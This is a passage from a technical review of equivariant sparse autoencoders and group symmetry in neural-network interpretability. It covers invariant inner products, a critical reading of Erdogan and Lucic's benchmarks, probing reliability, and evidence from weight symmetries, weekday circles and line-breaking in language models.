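The derivation above never required $\rho(g)$ to preserve lengths or angles. However, cosines and sparsity penalties depend on both. Consider a layer with two neurons in which a quarter turn acts by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $M^2 = -I$, so $M^4 = I$, as a group of four rotations requires. But $M$ halves the length of (1, 0), doubles that of (0, 1), and changes the angles between vectors. The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71, but it falls to 0.24 after a quarter turn maps them to (0, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5). Turning the images can therefore make two similar features look quite different.

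The change in length affects which latents are active. Suppose a third neuron responds to a colour regardless of rotation, and an ordinary TopK SAE has dictionary vectors of length 1 and $k = 1$. An upright image contains a shape with activations (1, 0, 0) and a colour with activations (0, 0, 0.7). If the encoder measures both strengths correctly, the SAE keeps the shape. After a quarter turn, the shape's strength falls to 0.5, below the colour's 0.7, so the SAE keeps the colour instead.

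An L1 penalty has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of two mirrored curve neurons with unequal responses.

For a finite group, there is always another way to measure lengths and angles that avoids this. Replace the ordinary dot product by its average over all transformed versions of the two vectors:

$$\langle v, w\rangle_G = \frac{1}{\lvert G\rvert}\sum_{g\in G} \big(\rho(g)v\big)\cdot\big(\rho(g)w\big) .$$

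Applying $\rho(u)$ to both vectors turns the term for $g$ into the term for $gu$, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order and doesn't change. The average is also an inner product, because the term for the identity makes $\langle v, v\rangle_G$ positive unless $v$ is zero. Every $\rho(g)$ is therefore orthogonal under this inner product. The textbook *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) gives this proof for complex vector spaces, and the same proof works for real ones.

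In the two-neuron example, the squared length of $(x, y)$ becomes $0.625x^2 + 2.5y^2$. The second neuron's squared activation has four times the weight of the first's, which corresponds to doubling the second neuron's activation. In the coordinates $(x, 2y)$, $M$ is an ordinary quarter turn, and the two vectors from before have a cosine of 0.45 at every orientation.

Gorton's comparison of whole dictionary vectors already contains this average. When the symmetry is exact, the dot product of two stacks is

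$$\sum_{g\in G} D^{(g)}_i\cdot D^{(g)}_j = \lvert G\rvert\,\big\langle D^{(e)}_i, D^{(e)}_j\big\rangle_G .$$

This construction therefore has two properties that an ordinary SAE lacks. Turning both features together leaves their similarity unchanged, even if the matrices distort lengths. The stack also has the same length for every copy of a feature, so the sparsity penalty weights all copies equally.

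The grids comparing blocks *within* one dictionary vector are more sensitive. Blocks related by the stabiliser are identical, so their cosine is still 1. Under an orthogonal action, all the other diagonal stripes are constant too, but under $M$, a latent with first block (1, 1) has cosines between successive blocks that alternate between −0.51 and 0.51. Uneven stripes are therefore a sign that the action isn't orthogonal or that the symmetry is inexact.

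The averaging argument also covers all rotations of a plane, with an integral in place of the sum, but it can fail for other infinite groups. If enlarging an image doubled every activation, no inner product could make that change orthogonal. Gorton suggests extending group crosscoders to scaling, which could run into this problem. A fitted $M$ that noise has shrunk could also have it, because applying $M$ repeatedly would shorten every vector.

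### Changing coordinates is not transforming the input

Doubling the second neuron's activation made $M$ orthogonal, but it would also change what an SAE learns. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines which changes of coordinates leave dictionary learning unaffected. Suppose every activation vector $h$ becomes $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed vector. Replacing the dictionary vectors $D_i$ with $AD_i$ and the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}A^{-1}$, and adjusting the biases, keeps every latent's value the same on every input.

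Applying $A$ changes the reconstruction error from $h - \hat h$ to $A(h - \hat h)$, which preserves the length of every possible error, and therefore the reconstruction loss, only if $A$ is orthogonal. For example, doubling the second neuron's activation makes its squared errors count four times as much, so training may produce a different dictionary.

Yao and colleagues treat changes to the latents separately. One could mix the dictionary vectors with any invertible matrix and apply its inverse to the latents without changing the reconstruction. A penalty on each latent's absolute value leaves only reorderings and sign changes. In a ReLU SAE, latents can't be negative, so only the reorderings remain.

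These coordinate changes are easy to confuse with $\rho(g)$, since matrices describe both. A coordinate change describes the *same* input with different numbers, and the researcher can choose any $A$. A rotation produces a *different* input in the same coordinates, and the network determines $\rho(g)$. In the new coordinates, the same rotation acts by $A\rho(g)A^{-1}$. Whether $\rho(g)$ is orthogonal can therefore depend on the coordinates. Whether one dictionary vector is an exact copy of another doesn't, because $D_j = \rho(u)D_i$ implies

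$$AD_j = \big(A\rho(u)A^{-1}\big)\,AD_i .$$

Some of this dependence on coordinates comes from the network itself. Yao and colleagues argue that a measurement isn't a property of the function a network computes if changing the weights can alter the measurement without altering the outputs. Their main example is attention, the part of a transformer that compares "query" and "key" vectors by dot products. In basic attention, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries, so cosines between keys depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

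A ReLU layer has a smaller version of this freedom, because doubling a neuron's output and halving all its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. Two networks could therefore compute the same function even if a quarter turn acts by an orthogonal matrix in one and by $M$ in the other.

Yao and colleagues accept that such geometry is a fact about one trained network, but want to see it hold across training runs before anyone draws wider conclusions. Gorton's similarities come from a single network, though averaging over the group makes some of them more robust. In the two-neuron example, the invariant inner product is unique up to scale, so the cosine of 0.45 doesn't depend on how the neurons are scaled. For features that combine an invariant part with a rotating part, the symmetry doesn't fix the relative weight of the two parts, so the cosine still depends on the coordinates.

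## Do equivariant sparse autoencoders recover better features?

In almost every published test, equivariant SAEs find or detect features better than ordinary SAEs do. However, all of these tests come from Erdogan and Lucic, who developed the method, and some give the equivariant SAEs information that the competing models lack. They presented a first version of the work, with experiments on synthetic images, at two workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In the extended version, they added experiments on simulated activations, galaxy images and blood cell images.

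The comparison covers equivariant SAEs and five alternatives. Narrow ordinary SAEs have the same number of latents as the equivariant ones. Wide ordinary SAEs have four times as many, enough for a separate latent at each quarter turn. Archetypal SAEs, also narrow or wide, restrict every dictionary vector to a weighted average of real activation vectors. The fifth alternative is the group crosscoder. The ordinary and archetypal SAEs train on both upright and rotated inputs.

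### Simulated features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Erdogan and Lucic started with simulated activation vectors of 16 entries, built from 8, 16, 18 or 32 known feature directions. With $N$ features, each is present with probability $1/N$, so an input contains one feature on average. Every feature that is present has strength 1. They then rotated the whole vector by applying a matrix $M$, with $M^4 = I$, zero to three times. Further runs used groups of 8, 16 and 32 elements.

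This task is harder for an ordinary SAE than the number of features suggests, because each feature can have a version for each of the four rotations. Eight features can have 32 versions, which is twice the number of dimensions, and 32 features can have 128.

The experiment measures three things:

- **Recovery** is the average cosine between the dictionary vectors and the known directions, after pairing them to make this average as high as possible.
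- **Detection** tests whether a simple classifier can tell from one or four latents if a feature is present. The latents are the ones whose values differ most between inputs with and without the feature.
- **Reconstruction error** is the mean squared difference between the SAE's inputs and outputs.

The equivariant SAEs did better than the ordinary ones at recovery and detection, especially when there were many features, but had larger reconstruction errors. The pattern was similar for the larger groups.

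Erdogan and Lucic fixed the canonical version of each feature in these runs. When they instead chose it at random in each run, performance fell slightly and varied more. The table gives averages over five runs for SAEs trained with the latent-invariance loss and four rotations. Detection is an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases that the classifier finds.

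| Known features | Recovery | Detection from one latent | Detection from four latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.930 |
| 16 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.842 |
| 18 | 0.861 | 0.678 | 0.841 |
| 32 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.630 |

The standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.14, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The drop in detection at 32 features is too large to be explained that way. Even when the autoencoder has the right symmetry built in, a single latent is a poor detector once there are twice as many features as dimensions.

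The simulation gives an equivariant SAE a large advantage because it matches the SAE's assumptions exactly, with one matrix rotating all the features together without error. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue that every type of SAE makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these determine which concepts the SAE can detect. They found that SAEs fail to recover concepts from synthetic data that violates those assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that training can find the symmetric solution when one exists, which was not guaranteed, but real activations may not have one.

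The recovery score also puts narrow ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage, because its formula uses only the canonical directions. If such an SAE learned one exact version of every feature, each at a random orientation, only about a quarter of its dictionary vectors would match their targets. Wide SAEs have enough latents to learn all the versions, so the comparison with them is fairer.

### How much of the change does the matrix explain?

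For real networks, Erdogan and Lucic first checked how well the fitted matrices predict the activations for rotated images. They report $R^2$, the share of the variance in those activations that the prediction accounts for.

A high $R^2$ can be misleading. If a network's activations barely change when the image rotates, predicting no change at all already gives a high score. For this reason, they also calculated $R^2$ with the identity matrix in place of $M$. Comparing the two scores gives the share of the change that $M$ explains:

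$$\frac{R^2_M - R^2_I}{1 - R^2_I}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published scores for four rotations.

| Network | $R^2$ with identity | $R^2$ with fitted matrix | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Galaxy model | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

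The convolutional network provides the only strong evidence for linear equivariance. A rotation changes most of its activations, and a single matrix predicts the new ones almost perfectly. But this network is a favourable case, because Erdogan and Lucic trained it themselves to reproduce the shape images, including rotated ones. They also took its activations before the ReLU, where Lenc and Vedaldi too found linear maps easier to fit.

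The vision transformer's score of 0.981 is almost as high, mostly because its activations hardly change. In the galaxy and blood-cell models, the matrix misses more than half of the change. By this measure, the hypothesis that a linear map explains most of a transformation's effect holds for the shape images but not for the two scientific models. The change in the galaxy model is also small, at about 9% of the variance.

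### 180 questions about shapes

The shape images have one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic used activations from the convolutional network, from a similar network without convolutions, and from a vision transformer that others had trained on ImageNet. They tested the SAEs with 180 yes-or-no questions of four kinds. For the C shape, examples would be:

- Is there a C anywhere in the image? (8 questions, one per shape)
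- Is there a C that opens upwards? (28 questions)
- Is there a C in the top left quadrant? (32 questions)
- Is there a C in the top left quadrant that opens upwards? (112 questions)

They answered the questions with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal state. Each probe was a set of 100 decision trees that could use only the few numbers that differed most between "yes" and "no" images. F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because, on the most specific questions, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 97% of the time but has an F1 score of zero.

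The scores listed in full are for probes on *reconstructed activations*, after $M$ has restored the orientation. A "probe feature" in these results is therefore one entry of the reconstructed activation vector, not a latent. The table shows the scores for four active latents, four probe features and four rotations, averaged over the three networks.

| Question about | Narrow ordinary SAE | Wide ordinary SAE | Best equivariant SAE |
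|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.747 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.563 | 0.464 | 0.767 |
| Shape and position | 0.274 | 0.222 | 0.405 |
| Shape, position and orientation | 0.343 | 0.275 | 0.511 |

The wide ordinary SAE had enough latents to give each version of a shape its own, but it scored lower than the narrow one on all four kinds of question. Archetypal SAEs did worse still, scoring 0.610 on the shape questions when narrow and 0.387 when wide.

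The full results cover 80 combinations of question type, number of active latents, number of probe features and symmetry group. The best equivariant SAE beat the ordinary and archetypal SAEs in 79 of them. The wide ordinary SAE beat it in the other, by 0.639 to 0.599, on questions about shape and position with eight active latents, 16 probe features, and both rotations and reflections. The full results don't include the group crosscoder.

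Equivariant SAEs have a smaller lead over ordinary ones when the probe can use more of the reconstruction. On the shape questions with eight active latents and four rotations, the best equivariant SAE beats the best ordinary one by 0.12 with one probe feature (0.465 to 0.343), but by only 0.04 with 16 (0.872 to 0.829). This suggests that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions contain most of the same information, but spread over more neurons.

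The results don't show that any of the three losses for training invariance is better than the others. In the table's setting, their scores on the shape questions range from 0.741 to 0.747, with standard errors of about 0.02.

### What the known rotation contributes

As Erdogan and Lucic define it, the restored reconstruction uses the true number of quarter turns, $p$, which the ordinary SAE doesn't have.

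This matters a great deal for the orientation questions because the four shapes turn together from fixed upright orientations, so $p$ determines the orientation of every shape.

A rule that ignores the image and answers "yes" whenever the known rotation would give the shape the right orientation scores higher than the narrow ordinary SAE, which had an F1 score of 0.563 on these questions. The rule finds every true case. Each quadrant contains a given shape with probability 1/8, so the shape appears somewhere in the image with probability $1 - (7/8)^4 \approx 0.41$, and 41% of the rule's "yes" answers are correct. Its F1 score is therefore $2 \times 0.41/1.41 \approx 0.59$.

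A real probe wouldn't learn this exact rule, because it normally outputs "yes" only when that is more likely than not, and 41% is below half. But a probe with access to $p$ only needs to detect the shape. When the rotation doesn't match the question, it outputs "no", which is always correct. All its errors come from images with the matching rotation, where the orientation question is the same as the shape question, so its F1 scores on the two kinds of question should be about equal.

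Depending on the loss, the equivariant SAEs scored 0.741 to 0.747 on the shape questions and slightly higher, 0.760 to 0.767, on the orientation questions. But adding orientation to the question lowered the narrow ordinary SAE's score from 0.667 to 0.563.

The comparison would be fairer if the ordinary SAE's probe were also given $p$. It could then detect the shape and check the rotation, and by the same reasoning would score about 0.667 on the orientation questions. The best equivariant SAE's lead would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. With reflections included, the ordinary SAE's score would rise from 0.374 to about 0.676, and the lead of the best equivariant SAE, which scores 0.731, would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06. These estimates assume that the probe detects shapes equally well at every orientation.

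Erdogan and Lucic report a larger lead for their method on questions that depend on orientation or position than on questions about shape alone. They take this as evidence that building in symmetry helps more when symmetry is more relevant to the task. The known rotation accounts for at least half of the lead on the orientation questions.

The position questions are harder to correct. Knowing $p$ doesn't reveal where a shape is, because every shape is equally likely to be in every quadrant. But the invariant code describes the upright image, in which the shape may be in a different quadrant, and $p$ moves it to the correct one, so the equivariant SAE uses $p$ to recover information that its code has discarded.

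The shape questions are the fairest test, since the rotation gives no clue to the answer. The equivariant SAE still leads there by 0.08 in the setting of the table. That is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the 0.20 on the orientation questions. (Always answering "yes" to a shape question also gives an F1 score of 0.59, so all the scores on these questions are closer to a trivial baseline than they look.)

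A stronger comparison would give the ordinary SAE the same information. One could add $p$ to its probe's inputs, or use the known $p$ to turn each image upright, encode it with an ordinary SAE trained on upright images, and apply $M^p$ to the reconstruction. If the second method did as well as the equivariant SAE, training the encoder to be invariant would bring no benefit when the rotation is known and would be useful mainly for images whose rotation is unknown.

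Only the code is available for those images. In the first version of the paper, probes on the latents did worse on questions that depend on the rotation, as Erdogan and Lucic expected.

### Galaxies and blood cells

The two scientific datasets avoid the problem of the known rotation, because rotating a galaxy or a cell doesn't change its type. GalaxyMNIST has four equally common classes of galaxy, and MLL23 has 18 equally common types of blood cell. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on GalaxyMNIST and about 6% of the time on MLL23.

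Both experiments use large networks that others trained for the relevant field. The galaxy model is a convolutional network trained on a million galaxy images and then on a further 170,000. Erdogan and Lucic took activations from a middle layer and treated the 256-channel vector at each position as a separate input. The blood-cell model, DinoBloom, is a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 single-cell images from 13 datasets. From DinoBloom, they used only the vector that summarises the whole image. The SAEs had 8, 16 or 32 active latents, and the probes were logistic regressions.

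In both cases, Erdogan and Lucic report that the equivariant SAEs learned features more useful for classification than those of ordinary SAEs, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is the best evidence that the method can help with real data. The advantage in classification extends to networks where the fitted matrix explains less than half of the change, probably because the encoder's training doesn't use the matrix.

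But these labels suit an invariant code particularly well, because they describe a galaxy's type, which doesn't depend on its orientation. The experiments therefore test whether an invariant code predicts invariant labels well, but not whether the model separates a feature from its orientation.

A simpler way to obtain an invariant code is to run an ordinary SAE on all four rotations of an image and average the four codes. This would need four runs of the network per image, whereas an equivariant SAE needs one. Erdogan and Lucic mention averaging over an orbit as a straightforward way to make any function invariant, but they don't include it among their five alternatives.

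Someone who only wants to classify galaxies may not need an SAE. Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that probes on the network's original activations are often more accurate than probes on any of the SAEs. They use probing to compare SAEs with one another and don't recommend SAEs as classifiers.

### How reliable is probing?

Probing SAEs has a mixed record on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary methods, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved the result on test data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result got slightly worse. SAEs also brought no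 consistent gain when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

One experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues closely resembles the problem of the known rotation. An earlier team had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones when the SAE probes could use every word of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on 19.6% of tasks, such probes beat ordinary probes that could use only the last word. When they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. As with the orientation questions, about half of the apparent advantage came from extra information.

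Their results also include a latent that isn't invariant when it should be. A latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it almost perfectly, but didn't fire at all on the French translation. Translation isn't a group action on text in any simple sense, so an equivariant SAE couldn't fix this, but the latent fails in the same way as a curve latent that misses rotated curves.

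The evidence on whether probes can rank SAEs correctly is more encouraging than these findings on whether SAEs beat other methods. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six common measures of SAE quality and found that the most reliable was a version of probing based on the 113 tasks. To test whether probing tracks quality, he trained 35 SAEs on simulated activations with known features. SAEs that recovered the true directions better tended to get higher probe scores, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could learn. Erdogan and Lucic cite this audit to support their choice of measure.

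The audit also found limits to probing that affect their results. In Chanin's simulation, probes on 16 latents reached an accuracy above 0.99 on single features for almost every trained SAE, although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so easy tasks cannot separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probing was also unreliable for ranking variants of the same design. Among four variants that differed in a single setting, a different one scored highest with 16-latent probes for each of three training seeds. The three invariance losses are also variants of one design, so the lack of a clear winner among them is unsurprising. Equivariant and ordinary SAEs differ more, so probing is better suited to comparing them.

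The number of tasks also matters. Chanin repeated the evaluation of one SAE with different random seeds and found that single-latent probes could reliably detect accuracy differences as small as 0.004 with 113 datasets, but only differences of 0.035 or more with five. The 180 shape questions are closely related because they all concern the same eight shapes. The galaxy and blood-cell results each depend on one dataset.

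Another, more basic mismatch is that Chanin tested probes on latents in language models, while the detailed shape scores come from probes on reconstructed activations. The decoder mixes the latents, so a few reconstructed neurons can distinguish the shapes and produce a high score even if no single latent corresponds to a shape. The simulation's detection scores, which use latents, are closer to what the audit supports.

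### Does accurate reconstruction make features less useful?

Erdogan and Lucic conclude from the better probes and larger errors that reconstruction quality can be inversely correlated with the usefulness of features when the data have symmetries. They warn against relying on reconstruction quality as the main measure of an SAE. The warning is sound, but part of the inverse correlation may come from how they measured the error.

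In the simulation with random canonical versions, the equivariant SAEs had errors between 0.093 and 0.098, regardless of the number of features. These errors are surprisingly large. If the feature directions have length 1, the average squared length of an input is about 1, so an SAE that always outputs zero would have an error of only 1/16 ≈ 0.063 per entry.

Suppose an equivariant SAE perfectly maps every input to its canonical version, but we compare its output with the rotated input without first applying $M$. The error is zero for the quarter of inputs with no rotation. For the others, the squared distance is about 2 if a rotated vector is roughly perpendicular to the original. The average squared distance is then about 1.5, or 1.5/16 ≈ 0.094 per entry.

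This is close to the published figures and, like them, doesn't depend on the number of features. It also fits the paper's definition of reconstruction error as the difference between an SAE's inputs and outputs. The match depends on assumptions about lengths and angles, so it doesn't prove the explanation. But if the explanation is right, the SAEs scored poorly on reconstruction in this experiment because they did what they were trained to do, and the result isn't evidence about whether reconstruction and usefulness conflict.

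Applying $M$ first removes this problem, but even a perfect canonical reconstruction then picks up the fitted matrix's errors when $M$ rotates it. For the blood-cell model, an $R^2$ of 0.883 leaves about 12% of the variance unexplained. An ordinary SAE has no such lower limit on its error. Its smaller error could therefore be due to the matrix alone, and wouldn't mean that good reconstruction makes its latents worse.

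Among SAEs of the same type, reconstruction accuracy and usefulness for probing seem to rise together. Allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier, and it also improved probe scores in the shape experiment with 16 probe features and four rotations. Going from four to eight active latents raised the best equivariant SAE's score on the shape questions from 0.780 to 0.872, and the narrow ordinary SAE's from 0.711 to 0.824. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes in language models.

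There is still good reason to expect reconstruction error and probing results to conflict. Reconstruction error penalises an SAE for losing anything that affects the activations, including the image's orientation. If a researcher wants to know only what kind of galaxy an image shows, some of that information is a distraction, and a code without it can be less complete but easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues also consider probing a better guide than reconstruction error, though they stress that both are proxies for the real goal, understanding the network.

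Reconstruction error distinguished similar SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure Chanin examined. But he warns that a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing, which is the risk in comparing an invariant model with one that isn't. For equivariant SAEs, it would help to report two errors: the distance between the canonical reconstruction and the canonical activations, which tests the SAE alone, and the distance between the restored reconstruction and the rotated activations, which tests the SAE and the matrix together.

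## Does the network use these transformations in its computation?

Nobody appears to have shown that a network computes with the transformations that a group crosscoder or an equivariant SAE describes. Researchers fit both models to the activations of one layer, and what later layers do with those activations doesn't affect the fit. Suppose the four curve neurons from the earlier example are perfect copies, but the only later neuron connected to them has a weight of 1 on the 0-degree neuron and 0 on the other three. The dictionary would show a complete family and an exact matrix $\rho(g)$, even though the network uses only one member.

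The weights can provide evidence that a network uses these transformations. If the next layer treats transformed copies of a feature alike, the weights should have the same symmetry as the features. Researchers can also intervene by changing a feature while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The best evidence from weights comes from image classifiers, and the most detailed interventions have been done on language models.

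### Symmetry in the weights

Let $W$ be the matrix of weights from one layer to the next, and let a rotation act by $\rho(g)$ on the first layer and by $\rho'(g)$ on the second. The weighted sums that enter the second layer transform correctly for every possible activation vector exactly when $W\rho(g) = \rho'(g)W$. If both matrices only permute neurons, this becomes a rule about single weights. Write $W_{a\to b}$ for the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$, and $ga$ for the copy of $a$ that takes over its activity after the rotation. Then

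$$W_{ga\,\to\, gb} = W_{a\,\to\, b}.$$

A weight therefore depends only on the relative transformation between the two features. If four curve neurons feed four similar ones in the next layer, the 16 weights reduce to four different numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_3 & w_2 & w_1\\ w_1 & w_0 & w_3 & w_2\\ w_2 & w_1 & w_0 & w_3\\ w_3 & w_2 & w_1 & w_0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $w_d$ is the weight from a curve to the one $d$ quarter turns further on. The ReLU that follows preserves the symmetry as long as the four later neurons have equal biases.

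In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each offset $p$ between the positions of the two neurons. A rotation also turns this grid, so the full rule is $W_{ga\to gb}(gp) = W_{a\to b}(p)$.

Olah and colleagues found circuits in InceptionV1 that roughly follow this rule. The simplest build rotated features from inputs that don't change under rotation. High-low frequency detectors, for example, take input from one combination of neurons that responds to fine detail and another that responds to coarse patterns. Since $ga = a$ for these inputs, the rule implies that all detectors in the family have the same weight grid, turned to different angles, and the weights show this pattern.

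Other circuits do the reverse and combine rotated inputs into an invariant output. For example, several green-purple contrast detectors, each at a different angle, feed centre-surround units for the same two colours, and the grids rotate from one input to the next. In some places, one type of circuit directly follows the other. The network first builds detectors for a boundary between colour and black-and-white, then combines them into units that respond to colour in the centre and black-and-white around it, or the other way round.

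When the features on both sides of a circuit rotate, the weight between two features should depend only on the angle between them. In the circuit from early to late curve detectors, each early curve detector excites the late one of the same orientation ($w_0 > 0$) and inhibits the one of opposite orientation ($w_2 < 0$). A circuit from colour contrast detectors to line detectors combines rotation and hue symmetries, so its weights depend on the relative angle but not on the hues. A change of colour across a line excites the line detector, and a change of colour along the line inhibits it.

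Olah and colleagues chose the four curve detectors partly for their clean weights, so these examples are not a random sample. They don't report how closely whole families follow the rule. Their network with built-in rotation provides an indirect check, because its architecture enforces the rule exactly and it still learned similar families. Such features can therefore arise without any asymmetry in the weights, but this doesn't show how closely InceptionV1's weights follow the rule.

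*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) examines the average weight grid of each layer in several trained networks, including VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-18. Most of the averages are highly symmetric about their centres, though a few in ResNet-18 are clearly not. This symmetry is weak evidence for the rule. Complete families that follow the rule would produce symmetric averages, because turning every grid in a family only reorders its members, but the asymmetries of unrelated grids pointing in random directions would also roughly cancel out.

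### Circles for weekdays and months

In language models, the group can act on concepts instead of images. Moving every weekday forward by one day generates a cyclic group with seven elements, and moving every month forward by one generates a cyclic group with 12. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found both cycles in ordinary SAEs that were not trained specifically to find them.

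Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE's dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in the correct order, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Cosine similarity was enough to find these groups, although it failed to sort latents by concept in the small test by Bhalla and colleagues. Picking out the circles still took some human judgement. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how poorly they split into simpler features, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th, and many other high-ranking groups had no obvious interpretation.

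One way to test whether networks use the circles is to ask them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't use them for this task, so finding circles with a dictionary doesn't show that the network computes with them.

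For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the word for the starting day. They:

1. found the plane in which the activations for the seven days form a circle;
2. replaced the position in that plane with the position for another day;
3. set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions, so that it carried no information about the original day;
4. compared the network's scores for the old and new answers.

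In early layers, changing only the activation's component in this plane had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with the one for a different day. Moving the point to positions between the days and to other distances from the centre indicated that its angle encodes the day.

They also tried the plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. After the intervention, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the questions. The SAE's plane worked better than the fitted plane when both were applied in other layers. In layer 6, the new answer scored 2.32 higher with the SAE's plane, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a dictionary can find directions that the network uses, although this one had no symmetry built in.

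### The network adds in a different group

Rotating the representation of the starting day changes the answer, but this doesn't show that the network finds the answer by rotating. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

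The main evidence comes from moving activations between questions. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that holds the result of a question about months and inserted it into a plain addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the network then output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different outputs, although both stand for September. In the cyclic group with 12 elements, 9 and 21 are the same element, so a network that added by rotating around the circle of months could not have distinguished them.

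The sum lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic. For each period, the contributions of a few neurons add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum. Most of this computation happens in just 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. A circle for the answer appears at the end of the question only several layers later.

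A dictionary built around the 12-month cycle would therefore describe the input correctly but miss the groups in which the network adds. The result doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues. Their intervention changed which month or day entered the calculation, and the answer would change in the same way whether the network then rotated, added or looked the answer up in a table.

It is also less clear that the activations represent times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts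 of similar size.

They then had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences with an hour, such as the time a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the network represents the time of day elsewhere.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that distances along such fitted curves match distances between the network's outputs. Gupta and colleagues found that the output changes smoothly only when the intervention is close to the last layer. When they moved the activation around the circle in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The scores for the weekday names contribute to this pattern, and days are discrete, so other circles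 may behave differently. For weekdays, the finite group of seven shifts fits the evidence better than the group of all rotations.

### Rotating a count to find the end of a line

Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a clearer case of a network applying a transformation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied it in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using text with a fixed line width. The network has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

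The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. Ten crosscoder latents tile this curve, with about two active at a time. The line width has a similar curve. A linear fit still predicts the character count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a simple linear classifier or regression can wrongly suggest that the network stores the count along a single direction.

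The comparison takes place in attention heads, which give more weight to earlier words whose keys have a larger dot product with the current word's query. A simplified version shows how this works. Place the count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ on a circle and the line width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$. If the weights of the head rotate the count by a further angle $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product is

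$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The result depends only on the difference between $k$ and $i$, just as the weights between curve detectors depend only on the angle between them. The same head therefore works for lines of any width. If both numbers lay along single directions, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$ and would have no peak near the end of the line.

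Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights align the two curves in this way. One head isn't enough, because it gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so several heads with different offsets work together. Unlike a circle, the real curves have two ends, so shifting the count is only approximately a group action, and only away from the ends.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the subspace that holds the count greatly increased the network's prediction error only where a line break came next. In a line with 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the network predicted a line break, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a similar experiment on a small network during training. Deleting the subspace had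 no effect early in training but began to have one as the curve formed.

This study provides both kinds of evidence, since the weights perform the alignment and the interventions change the output as predicted. But it required extensive manual work on one behaviour, and the researchers knew in advance which quantity to look for.

### Swapping latents between languages

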